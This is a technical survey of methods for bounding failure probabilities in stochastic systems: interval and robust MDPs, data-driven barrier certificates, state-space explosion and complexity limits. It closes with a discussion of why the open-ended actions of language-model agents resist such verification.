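*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) called the statistics in these methods "quite naive", and Kueffner and colleagues found a more serious fault. Most of the methods repeat a cycle of sampling, estimating and solving until the bounds are close enough, and they use the whole permitted error in every cycle. This is the same mistake the engineer made earlier, and it invalidates the methods' correctness proofs. Only one earlier method had a sound argument for dividing the error between cycles, but a bug in its code divided it incorrectly.

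Kueffner and colleagues use a confidence sequence for each action in each state, so the program can update its bounds after every sample. Their best variant directly bounds the average value of the next state instead of the individual probabilities, because the Bellman equations require only that average. On average, their program needed about 50 times fewer samples than a corrected version of the earlier method.

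For an unbounded horizon, these guarantees also require some prior knowledge. A coin with any positive probability of heads will eventually land heads, but no finite series of tails can distinguish it from a coin that can't. The user therefore has to know either which transitions are possible or a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Without this knowledge, a single unseen transition could raise the probability of eventual failure from 0 to 1.

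## What if the transition probabilities are not known exactly?

A modeller who writes that a fast robot reaches the edge with probability 0.1 has usually measured or guessed that number. The true value may be 0.08 or 0.12, and a bound computed from the table may not hold for it. In the board game that Volk and colleagues use as their example, small changes to the die matter much more than the players' strategy. The players win with probability 0.63 if they choose well and the die is fair. If each face may have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the best winning probability can be as low as 0.43 or as high as 0.80.

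### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. For example, "docked 0.9, edge 0.1" and "docked 0.88, edge 0.12" are 0.02 apart.

Take two Markov chains with the same states, and suppose that from every state their distributions for the next state are at most ε apart. Then their probabilities of failing within T steps differ by at most εT:

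1. Start both chains in the same state and draw their next states together. Two distributions at most ε apart overlap so much that the draws can agree with probability at least 1 − ε, while each draw on its own still has the right distribution.
2. If the draws agree, the chains are again in the same state, and the argument repeats. Both chains therefore follow the same path for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.
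3. On a shared path, either both chains fail or neither does. The failure probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is at most εT.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general version that lets the chains have different states, as long as the states match closely enough. They also show that no tighter bound holds in general. If one chain never fails and the other fails with probability ε at every step, their probabilities of failing within T steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

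With ε = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, εT is 1, so the bound gives no information. The sharper form gives 0.63, which is hardly better. Yet an error of 0.0001 is already so small that, by Hoeffding's formula, measuring a single probability that accurately takes about 184 million samples. A controller that takes 100 steps per second reaches 10,000 steps in only 100 seconds.

The bound is weak because it must cover models in which every error leads straight to failure. In most models the errors have a smaller effect, which a model checker can compute.

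### Letting an opponent choose the probabilities

In a robust MDP, each action in each state has a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. An imaginary opponent, called "nature", picks a distribution from the set. In an interval MDP, the set is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each transition's probability, and nature can pick any probabilities within the limits that sum to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the theory.

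The Bellman equation for the worst-case failure probability gains a second maximum:

x(s) = maxₐ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′) · x(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions allowed for action a in state s. A designer who wants the safest policy replaces the first "max" with "min" and keeps the second.

Let p be the probability that "fast" takes the robot to the edge, and suppose that p is between 0.08 and 0.12. Under "always fast", the equations are x(corridor) = p · x(edge) and x(edge) = 0.9 · x(corridor) + 0.1, so

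x(corridor) = 0.1p / (1 − 0.9p).

This is 0.0086 for p = 0.08 and 0.0135 for p = 0.12. The robot therefore meets its 2 percent requirement for every p in the interval, over an unbounded horizon. The εT bound could not have shown this, because with ε = 0.02 it already allows an error of 0.2 after ten steps.

When an action has more than two outcomes, the model checker solves the inner problem by sorting. Suppose that "slow" leads to docked with probability 0.45 to 0.55, to the corridor with 0.43 to 0.53, and to the edge with 0.01 to 0.03:

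1. Give each outcome its lower limit. These add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to distribute.
2. Raise the worst outcome, the edge, to its upper limit of 0.03. This uses 0.02.
3. Give the remaining 0.09 to the next worst, the corridor, which rises to 0.52. Docked stays at 0.45.

With these probabilities, the failure probability under "always slow" is 0.0066 instead of 0.0040.

The certificates for ordinary MDPs still work because the new Bellman operator is also monotone, provided the check of the table uses nature's worst choice for each action. Value iteration and policy iteration still work too. According to Suilen and colleagues, linear programming works when the policy and nature both maximize or both minimize the probability of failure, as they do in a worst case over all policies. When one maximizes and the other minimizes, the straightforward program is no longer convex.

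The usual algorithms also need to know which transitions are possible, and this knowledge can lower the worst case. Suppose we know only that each distribution in the corridor and at the edge is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the one in the table. The robot could then go directly from the corridor to fallen, and the worst case for "always fast" rises to 0.035, which is too high to meet the requirement.

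### When the unknowns are connected

An interval MDP assumes that the choice of transition probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in any other. This assumption, called rectangularity, never invalidates an upper bound on the probability of failure, because ignoring links between states only adds to the set of possible models, but it can make the bound too pessimistic.

Suppose the robot drives down two corridors in a steady crosswind of unknown strength and direction. A wind that pushes it towards the drop in one corridor pushes it away from the drop in the other, so it falls with probability 0.02 + d in the first corridor and 0.02 − d in the second, where d is between −0.01 and 0.01. The total failure probability is then at most 0.0397. An interval MDP allows any probability from 0.01 to 0.03 in each corridor independently, so its worst case is 0.03 in both, which gives a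 bound of 0.059. This bound is about 50 percent too high for a steady wind, but it is correct if the wind can turn while the robot is between corridors.

Keeping track of such connections is expensive. Suilen and colleagues report that, for discounted rewards, even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard in general once the unknowns in different states depend on each other. There are two common compromises:

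- The modeller can list a few complete models, such as one for each wind direction. A fixed policy is easy to check, one model at a time. Finding the best policy is harder, because a good policy may use its experience to work out which model it is in.
- The modeller can keep the unknown as a symbol, such as d, wherever it occurs. Storm can then compute the failure probability as a formula in d, but Volk and colleagues found that the formula was already very large for a version of the board game with 90 states. Storm can also check a whole range of values without computing the formula.

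### Intervals from data

One source of intervals is measurement. As in the sampling methods of the previous section, the engineer counts the outcomes of each action in each state. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Divide the permitted error, such as 5 percent, among the unknown probabilities.
2. Turn each count into a confidence interval that uses only its share of the error.
3. Solve the resulting interval MDP for the worst case.

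Suppose that a robot always goes fast, that 100 of 1,000 moves from the corridor lead to the edge, and that 100 of 1,000 visits to the edge end in a fall. If the permitted 5 percent error is split equally between the two unknown probabilities, each has an upper Clopper–Pearson limit of about 0.12. The robot is most likely to fall when both probabilities are at these limits, so, with 95 percent confidence, its probability of falling is at most 0.12 × 0.12 / (1 − 0.12 × 0.88), or about 0.016.

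As with any confidence interval, the 95 percent describes the procedure that produced the robot's bound of 0.016. Up to one in twenty bounds produced this way could be wrong, and by any amount, so a failure bound of one in a billion with 95 percent confidence is much less reassuring than it sounds.

The data also have to cover the dangerous states. In this example, the engineers need 1,000 visits to the edge and have to let the robot fall about 100 times. If they collect all the data on a dry floor, the intervals don't apply to a wet one.

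### Intervals from a grid

The other source of intervals is the abstraction of a continuous system into a finite one. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose a bounded region and divide it into cells, none of which contains both safe and unsafe states. Count leaving the region as failure.
2. Pick one point in each cell, such as its centre.
3. For each action, compute the probability that a system at that point lands in each of the cells, and use these numbers as the transition probabilities.
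4. Solve the finite MDP.

The answer is only approximate because the real system is rarely at the chosen point. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) and *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) warn that a policy computed on the grid may not achieve the same probability on the original system.

Bian and Abate's theorem bounds the error in terms of ε, the largest total variation distance between the landing probabilities from two points in the same cell. Their example is a weather model that tracks whether it rains and how humid it is, with humidity divided into 1,000 cells. The computed probability of two rainy days in a row within the next three days is 0.3654. With ε = 0.001, by the theorem, this is within 0.003 of the exact answer, which is 0.3658. Over a year, the same ε would allow an error of about 0.31.

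An interval MDP avoids this accumulation. The modeller computes the lowest and highest probability of each transition over all points in a cell, rather than at just one. The true transition probabilities lie within these intervals wherever the system is in the cell, so a bound that covers every choice of probabilities within them holds for the original system with no error term, however long the horizon.

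For the cart, which moves from x to 0.5x + w, take the cell from 0.1 to 0.2. The limits are:

| Next position | From x = 0.1 | From x = 0.2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.023 to 0.159 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.683 | 0.477 | 0.477 to 0.683 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.157 | 0.477 | 0.157 to 0.477 |
| above 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.001 to 0.023 |

Intervals make the results pessimistic, because nature can pick 0.159 for "below 0" and 0.023 for "above 0.2" at the same time, although no single position in the cell gives both. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) finds that such spurious distributions often make the results overly conservative, and adds limits on the total probability of groups of cells. In the example, the cart lands outside the range from 0 to 0.2 with probability at most 0.160, but the spurious distribution gives 0.182, so a limit on the cells outside that range would exclude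 it. Mathiesen (2026), in *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, describes the system's movement in finer-grained parts to save memory, and finds that this also tightens the sets of allowed distributions.

The step-function barrier certificates described earlier rely on the same limits on the transition probabilities between cells, and Mathiesen's thesis works out the connection between the two methods. If the noise distribution is also unknown, the modeller has to estimate the limits from samples and widen them to allow for sampling error. The result, as in the robot example, is a bound on the failure probability together with a confidence level for the data.

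### Barrier certificates for a range of noise distributions

A barrier certificate limits the average next value of B, and this average depends on the noise. Some certificates require little information about the noise. The cart's first certificate, x², used only the mean and variance, so its bound of 0.025 over 10 steps holds for any noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The exponential certificate gave a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴³, but this relies on the noise being normally distributed even at values far larger than an engineer could expect to record. Tighter bounds generally require more knowledge about rare, large disturbances.

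A distributionally robust certificate must satisfy the inequality for every distribution in a chosen set. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the set of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance θ of the distribution of the recorded samples. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In one common version, it is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance moved.

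Suppose the cart's recorded noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and θ is 0.01. The root-mean-square noise is then at most 0.06. The largest average rise in x² is 0.06² = 0.0036 per step, so the bound for 10 steps goes up from 0.025 to 0.036.

For more complicated systems, duality replaces a condition on each of the infinitely many distributions with one condition per recorded noise value. Each new condition includes a penalty for moving the noise away from its recorded value. If the system is polynomial, a sum-of-squares solver can then search for the certificate and a controller.

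Chen and colleagues tested the value of robustness on a heating controller, for which they solved the Bellman equations instead of searching for a barrier. The controller had to bring a room to a target temperature within 12 steps with probability at least 0.9. They repeated the test 100 times with fresh noise samples:

| Noise samples | θ | Robust controller succeeded | Controller that trusted the samples succeeded |
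|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Here "succeeded" means that the controller reached the required probability under the true noise. These results are better than the theory guarantees. As Chen and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only if the true distribution is in the set, and a handful of samples can hardly ensure that.

In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea while the system is running. Their filter determines when to switch from a high-performance controller to a certified backup. It simulates the system under sampled disturbances and compares the fraction of simulations that fail with a threshold adjusted for the Wasserstein distance. They tested it on three systems, including a racing car and a fighter jet.

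### Barrier certificates from samples

Other methods build the certificate directly from noise samples and attach a confidence level. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design*, require B to be at most some number M everywhere, and require

B(next state) + ν ≤ B(x) + c

for every safe state x and every sampled noise value, where ν is a safety margin. With high confidence, a fresh noise value then violates this inequality with probability at most ε. Even when it does, B is at most M, so a margin of ν = εM/(1 − ε) is enough to keep the average next value of B at or below B(x) + c. The usual bound, B(x) + cT, follows.

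The amount of data this method needs grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, so high confidence requires little extra data. However, the bound weakens as the horizon grows. B can't fall from its lowest point, so c has to be at least ν, which is at least ε because M is at least 1. The bound for T steps is therefore at least εT, so with ε = 0.0001 it again gives no information after 10,000 steps.

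Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compare three designs in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They assume that the function f in the system's equation is known and only the noise distribution is unknown.

Two of the designs use a function h that is positive only inside a certified region within the safe set. From any safe state, every sampled noise value must keep h at or above 0.99 times its current value, so none of the sampled values can take the system out of the region. One design bounds the probability that a new noise value breaks this condition using the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of functions. The other does so using scenario optimisation, a theory of solutions that satisfy every sampled constraint. The third design uses an ordinary barrier B and replaces its expected next value with the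 sample average plus a margin τ, derived from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise.

The table gives the number of samples their formulas require for a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables at 99.9 percent confidence, with ε = 0.01 for the first two designs and τ = 0.01 for the third.

| Design | Noise samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | about 66,000 | one step, from a state chosen in advance |
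| Scenario optimisation | about 4,400 | k steps, from every state in the certified region |
| Rademacher complexity | tens of millions | one step, from a state chosen in advance |

Guarantees for a state chosen in advance don't extend to several steps, because the state after the first step is random and the confidence level doesn't cover all possible states at once. The scenario design's confidence level does cover them all, so the probability of staying safe for k steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. On a two-variable system with ε = 0.01, the design guaranteed, with 99.9 percent confidence, a five-step safety probability of at least 0.9509. The certified region covered about 65 percent of the safe set. A method that had to work for every possible disturbance certified 45 percent, but its guarantee has no time limit. On a predator–prey model, that method certified nothing, while the scenario design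 with ε = 0.05 guaranteed a three-step safety probability of at least 0.857.

On a jet engine model, the first two designs produced no certified region even with ε = 0.99. The third design worked, and its one-step bounds on the probability of safety were on average only about 0.01 lower than those computed with the true noise distribution.

Wu and colleagues also question the reasoning behind some earlier data-driven certificates. Those methods bound the sampling error for one fixed barrier function, but use the same samples to choose the function. As with the worst-looking policy in the previous section, the chosen function's result may be partly due to chance, so a valid proof has to cover every function the search could have returned.

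### Hazards that are not in the model

None of these methods covers a hazard that is missing from the state description. Intervals allow for error only in the probabilities of the listed transitions, and noise samples show only how the system varied during recording. If the passer-by from the first section is not in the model and never appeared during the recordings, the bound does not account for that person, however wide the intervals or high the confidence level.

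A modeller can add a catch-all transition from every state to failure, with probability at most ε. But someone has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for events that nobody has thought of or recorded. Even a well-justified ε can increase the failure probability over T steps by as much as εT.

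## How large an environment can each method handle?

The most direct way to cover a missing hazard is to add it to the model, but each addition multiplies the number of states. If the passer-by from the first section can stand in any of 100 places, including them gives the robot's model up to 100 times as many states. This growth matters most for model checking, which normally stores a value for every state.

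### State-space explosion

A model with 40 yes-or-no variables has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 10¹². A grid with 100 cells in each of 6 dimensions also has 10¹² cells. Twenty delivery robots with four states each have 4²⁰ joint states, which is also 2⁴⁰. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, dimensions or robots, which researchers call state-space explosion. These counts are upper limits, because a model checker builds only the states the system can reach from its initial state.

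For 2⁴⁰ states, value iteration needs nearly 9 terabytes to store one eight-byte number per state, and the transitions usually take several times as much. A computer that updates 100 million states per second would need about three hours for each round, in which it updates every state once. At that speed, the 70,681 rounds that the consensus protocol needed in an earlier section would take about 25 years. Doubling both the memory and the speed would allow only one more yes-or-no variable, because each added variable doubles the number of states.

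In practice, full tables are much smaller than this. The formally verified solver from 2025 handled models with up to 100 million states, while the certified runs from the same year usually timed out above 10 million states.

Barrier certificates need no table of states, but they require more computation as the number of variables grows. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2023) collects benchmark problems for tools that verify noisy systems with continuous states. All but one have at most 11 continuous variables. The exception is a chain of integrators with 50 variables and linear equations. A grid with only two cells per dimension would have 2⁵⁰ cells, about 10¹⁵, so a tool has to exploit the linear equations instead. Abate and colleagues describe these tools as at an early stage compared with those for systems without probabilities.

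Statistical model checking is the least affected by the size of the environment, because a simulator stores only the current state, which takes 40 bits in the first example. The method's difficulties are rare failures and the choice of policy.

### What complexity theory rules out

If the input is a full table of states and transitions, linear programming finds the worst-case failure probability in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) discusses a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that solving MDPs is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could solve every MDP very quickly, they could do the same for every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers think this is unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible. Processors can share the work within a round of value iteration,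 but this doesn't reduce the number of rounds. MDPs without random transitions have fast parallel algorithms, so the randomness is part of the difficulty.

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table can still be too slow when the table has 10¹² rows. Users write a short description instead, such as a PRISM program, so it matters how the running time grows with the length of that description. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that for compactly described MDPs, even approximating the largest expected reward to within a fixed amount is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this approximation problem has none either, and that conclusion needs no unproven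 assumption.

The proof turns a Boolean circuit into an MDP:

1. The system starts at the circuit's output gate and moves backwards towards the inputs.
2. At an OR gate, the policy picks which of the two incoming wires to follow. At an AND gate, chance picks, with probability ½ each. (An extra bit of state deals with NOT gates.)
3. The system earns a reward if it ends at an input whose value is 1.
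4. If the circuit outputs 1, some policy always earns the reward. If it outputs 0, every policy sometimes misses it.

A short description can encode a circuit with exponentially many gates, and evaluating such circuits is EXP-hard. The proof uses rewards so large that even a tiny chance of missing one noticeably changes the average. Failure probabilities never exceed 1, so the approximation result doesn't carry over directly to them. But if reaching an input with value 1 counts as failure, the same construction shows that it is EXP-hard to decide whether some policy makes failure certain.

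A long finite horizon can make a problem hard even when the model is a small table. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove that deciding whether a given action is the best first step, with a stated number of steps remaining, is EXPTIME-hard even when the aim is only to reach a target state. The horizon is part of the input, and a horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, but value iteration needs a billion rounds to handle it.

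The unbounded horizon is easier than a finite one because a memoryless policy is enough. The failure probability over an unbounded horizon is also an upper bound for every finite horizon, so an engineer who faces a very long horizon can try the unbounded one first. If the system is certain to fail eventually, this bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

The problem changes again if the policy can't see the whole state, for example because the robot's sensor can't distinguish the edge from the corridor. Lusena and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best value of such a model over a finite horizon unless P = PSPACE, which would mean that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can also be solved in polynomial time. Few theorists expect P = PSPACE, but nobody has disproved it.

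Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable over an unbounded horizon. No algorithm can determine, for every model of this kind, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Their result doesn't depend on any assumption either.

An upper bound on the probability of failure over all policies is still available, because a policy that sees the whole state can do anything that a policy with a poor sensor can do. The ordinary worst case therefore also covers the poor sensor, though the bound may be very loose. The undecidability is a bigger obstacle for a designer who wants the *best* policy with limited sensors. The usual solution is to restrict the policy's memory. Lusena and colleagues show that deciding whether a memoryless policy with a positive value exists is NP-complete, which is hard but decidable.

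### Lower bounds that lost their support

Some of the more precise results on running time assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false. It held, roughly, that no algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, can do much better than trying every combination of values. It implied the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which satisfiability takes exponential time even for formulas with three variables per clause.

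In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which also refuted the strong exponential time hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n).

*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) contains the affected results for MDPs. Suppose an MDP has m transitions, and a user lists about m sets of states and asks whether at least one of them has a policy that is certain to reach it. The paper's best algorithm takes time roughly proportional to m², or 10¹² steps for a million transitions. If the strong hypothesis is true, no algorithm can take time proportional to m^1.9, or to any other power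 of m below 2. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved similar bounds for lists of sets to avoid, to visit infinitely often or to visit only finitely often, and for Rabin conditions.

The refutation removes one reason for thinking that no faster algorithm exists for these problems, but it doesn't provide one. Chatterjee and colleagues also base the same bounds on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which follows from the strong hypothesis but could be true even if that hypothesis is false. Their separate bounds for models with n states and k sets depend on an assumption about multiplying Boolean matrices, and they knew of no relation between that assumption and the strong hypothesis.

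The basic safety check, whether some policy is certain to avoid a single unsafe set, still takes linear time and requires no assumption.

### Using regularity

The hardness results describe the worst case, but real systems often have structure that a program can exploit. A decision diagram stores a table as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the variables. If two branches have identical continuations, it stores the continuation only once.

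Suppose a machine has 40 parts, each working or broken, and the value of a state depends only on how many are broken. A decision diagram that tests the parts one at a time needs, at each step, only one node for each possible number of broken parts found so far, so 820 nodes are enough to cover all 10¹² states. The order of the tests can greatly affect the size of the diagram. If two robots have 20-bit positions and collide when the positions are equal, a diagram that compares the positions bit by bit needs about 60 nodes. A diagram that tests all of the first position before the second needs more than a million, because it needs a separate branch for each possible first position.

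Decision diagrams work well for graph searches, where each state is either in the set or outside it. They help less once value iteration has given nearly every state its own number, because few branches are then identical. Kwiatkowska and colleagues accordingly find that the diagrams suit randomised distributed algorithms, whose models are very regular and for which many of the questions are about whether something happens with probability 1. Analysing the largest models in their survey, Markov chains of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states, also depended on this regularity.

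Merging equivalent states is another way to use regularity. Two states are equivalent, or bisimilar, if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. For the twenty delivery robots, only the number at the edge matters, not which ones they are. There are 1,771 ways to divide twenty identical robots among four states, so merging reduces 10¹² combined states to 1,771. Merging still works if the robots affect each other, provided they all do so in the same way.

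If the robots don't affect each other, we don't need the merged model. Each robot falls with probability at most 0.0110, so the probability that at least one of the twenty falls is at most 1 − (1 − 0.0110)²⁰, or about 0.20.

Because merging preserves the answer to every temporal logic requirement, even a small difference between two states prevents them from being merged, whether or not the difference affects the requirement being checked.

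### Taking shortcuts

*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) removes states that make no difference to a given requirement. Suppose the requirement is that every request eventually receives an answer. A request followed immediately by an answer has the same effect on the automaton that tracks this requirement as an answer alone. The method can therefore replace those two steps with one, whose probability is the product of the two, and delete the state in between if no other path uses it.

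The method is similar to the path abstraction described earlier, but it handles requirements on infinite runs. It works only on Markov chains, so the policy has to be fixed in advance.

Matsumoto and colleagues compared three options: Storm on its own, their new workflow with shortcuts turned off, and the full workflow. Even without shortcuts, the new workflow builds the product with the automaton itself and passes Storm a model with fewer labels. Each row shows one requirement:

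| Model | States before | States after | Storm alone | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault-tolerant circuit | 18,826,082 | 7,879,952 | 1,055 s | 1,065 s | 494 s |
| anonymity protocol | 359,622 | 272,262 | 16.1 s | 3.5 s | 5.7 s |
| file transfer protocol | 5,192 | 3,469 | 0.33 s | 0.35 s | 0.25 s |
| leader election | 4,244 | 4,227 | 0.27 s | 0.04 s | 0.44 s |

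On the circuit, shortcuts removed more than half of the states and halved the time, while merging equivalent states made no difference (1,056 seconds). On the leader election protocol, shortcuts removed only 17 states but increased the number of transitions in the product from 5,268 to 132,103. Such increases happen when a deleted state has many incoming and many outgoing transitions, because each incoming transition must be connected separately to each outgoing one.

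The largest speed-up over Storm was about 18 times, on a contract-signing protocol. Shortcuts did not cause this speed-up, because the workflow was slightly faster there with shortcuts turned off. The circuit is better evidence for the method, and it is the only model in the test large enough for the time saved to matter much.

### Exploring only the likely states

Some models have infinitely many states but spend nearly all their time in a few of them. A state of a chemical model, for example, is a list of molecule counts, and the counts may have no upper limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe tools that build only part of such a model. STAMINA explores the model in stages and passes each partial model to PRISM or Storm. PET combines partial exploration with value iteration. Other tools group the counts into ranges.

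The result can still be sound when the program leaves part of the model unexplored. The program can count every exit from the explored part as a failure to get an upper bound, then as safe to get a lower bound. If the worst-case probability of failing inside the explored part is 0.004, and the system leaves that part with probability at most 0.0001 under any policy, the true worst-case probability of failure is between 0.004 and 0.0041.

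The "under any policy" condition is hard to meet because a policy that aims for a state may reach it easily, even if ordinary behaviour almost never does. The method is therefore most useful on Markov chains. It also works poorly for rare failures. A leftover probability of 0.0001 is small enough when the requirement is 2 percent, but far too large when it is one in a million, and the program then has to explore much further.

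When a finite model is slightly too big for memory, a simpler option is to store it on disk, as the Modest Toolset's mcsta can do. This is slower but requires no assumption about which states matter.

### Solving one part at a time

A strongly connected component is a set of states that can all reach each other. Once a system leaves one, it can never come back. A program can therefore start with the last components and work backwards, solving a small set of equations for each one using the values already found for later components.

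Suppose a robot has a million possible positions and 100 battery levels, and its battery only runs down. No component spans two battery levels, so the program can solve 100 problems of a million states each instead of one problem with 100 million. If the robot can recharge, the levels form one large component and the program has to solve them together.

Hartmanns and Modderman (2025), in *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited (extended version)*, prove that for Markov chains the division doesn't have to follow the components. A program could therefore use the path abstraction described earlier to solve the rechargeable robot's model in pieces too, if the policy is fixed. However, path abstraction can add very many transitions between the edges of a piece, as it did for the leader election protocol.

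### What engineers have applied the methods to

The Bluetooth study concerned device discovery, the procedure devices use to find each other. The analysts built several Markov chains to compare versions of the protocol specification and to see how much their modelling assumptions mattered. A Markov chain cannot leave a choice open, so they had to assign a probability to everything uncertain in the model.

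Model checking can also provide evidence for general results that it can't prove. Herman's algorithm lets a network of processes recover from a faulty configuration by making random moves. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations take longest to recover from on average, and model checking supported their conjecture. But a finite model covers only one size of network, and proving the conjecture for every size took more than ten years, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues.

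The robotics applications keep their models small by leaving out most of the geometry. In their 2022 review, Kwiatkowska and colleagues show a map that researchers used to model a mobile robot exploring an office building. The map is a network of locations, and each action moves the robot to a neighbouring location with some probability. A building with 50 locations needs about 50 states, while a grid of 10-centimetre squares for a floor 50 metres on each side would need 250,000, even without the robot's direction or speed. The network model can't represent a near miss between two locations, and it includes people in the corridor only through their effect on the probabilities.

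One long-running project used this kind of model for robots in offices and care homes. Their control software repeatedly solved an MDP to balance several goals as the map changed. In another project, researchers planned how autonomous underwater vehicles should collect data from a network of sensors. In a real-world trial, the resulting policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones.

That trial is evidence that the model was good enough to choose between policies, but it doesn't confirm a failure probability. The closest thing to a direct check comes from biology, where researchers modelled a cell-signalling pathway and laboratory results later matched the model checker's output. The model was a hypothesis about a poorly understood mechanism, so the experiments tested that mechanism as much as the numbers.

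Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe no case in which anyone compared a proven failure bound with failures counted in the field. For small bounds the comparison would take a very long time, because supporting a claimed failure probability of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. A failure rate clearly above the bound would show that the model is wrong, but a rate below it could just mean that the bound is loose.

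### The three methods side by side

The cases in this table come from different problems and computers, so they indicate the scale of each method rather than a ranking.

| | Probabilistic model checking | Barrier certificates | Statistical model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the cost | number of states and transitions, and rounds of iteration | number of continuous variables, and the complexity of the function | number and length of runs, which grow as failures become rarer or the margin narrower |
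| Large cases reported | over 10¹⁰ states for regular Markov chains; about 10⁸ with a full table | eight dimensions with step functions; four with neural networks | no fixed limit on states; a seven-queue network with an overflow probability near 10⁻¹⁴ |
| What the result guarantees | the failure probability of the model, within a tolerance if the algorithm is sound | an upper bound for the model, possibly a very loose one | an estimate or verdict with a stated chance of error, if the statistical method is sound |
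| Covers all policies? | yes | yes, if the inequality holds for every action; otherwise only for the certified controller | normally no; methods that do so must store counts for each state and action |

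## What happens when the set of possible actions is open-ended?

A bound that holds for every policy covers only policies that choose from the actions in the model. A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model decide what to do next. It can write any text, run any code and call tools such as a mail program with any content, so nobody can list all its possible actions.

### Where each method uses the action set

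In model checking, the Bellman operator takes a maximum over the actions available in each state, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues accordingly define an MDP with a finite set of actions. If the model lists every possible action, computing the maximum can reveal behaviour that nobody thought of. In a security study they describe, the model listed the calls an attacker could make to an interface that handles PINs, and the analysis found unexpected sequences of calls that revealed a PIN. But if the interface had an undocumented call, the list would omit it, and the computed worst case would not account for attacks that use it.

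A barrier certificate that covers all policies must satisfy its inequality for every possible action. Simulation doesn't require a list of possible actions, but its results apply only to the policy used in the runs.

### A continuum of actions

An infinite set of actions is manageable if its effects follow a simple formula. Suppose the cart's software can also push it by any amount u between −0.1 and 0.1, so that it moves from x to 0.5x + u + w. With B(x) = x², the average next value of B is (0.5x + u)² + 0.0025. For any fixed x, this expression curves upwards as u varies, so it is largest at u = −0.1 or u = 0.1, and checking those two values is enough. The largest average rise in B is about 0.0158 per step. A cart that starts in the middle therefore fails within 10 steps with probability at most 0.16, whatever pushes the software applies.

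In continuous time, many machines follow an equation of the form dx = (f(x) + h(x)u) dt + g(x) dw, where u is the action. The average rate of change of B is then

(f(x) + h(x)u) · B′(x) + ½ · g(x)² · B″(x).

For a given state, everything here except u is a known number, so "the rate is at most c" is a linear inequality in u. A program can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

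*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the probability of safety itself. The method computes in advance the probability that the system stays safe over a long period, then limits how fast the actions may let that probability fall on average. The controller can be a neural network that nobody has analysed, because the filter corrects its output at every moment. The method relies on a known equation and a controller with access to the exact state.

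### Why text and code are harder

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The lack of structure is a bigger obstacle than the number of texts, since two checks were enough for the cart even though it has infinitely many possible pushes. The commands `rm -r ./data` and `rm -r /data` differ by one character, but the first deletes a folder inside the current one and the second deletes a folder at the top level of the file system. Checking one command therefore doesn't show whether a similar one is safe. If the action is a program, predicting its effects can be impossible, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a given file.

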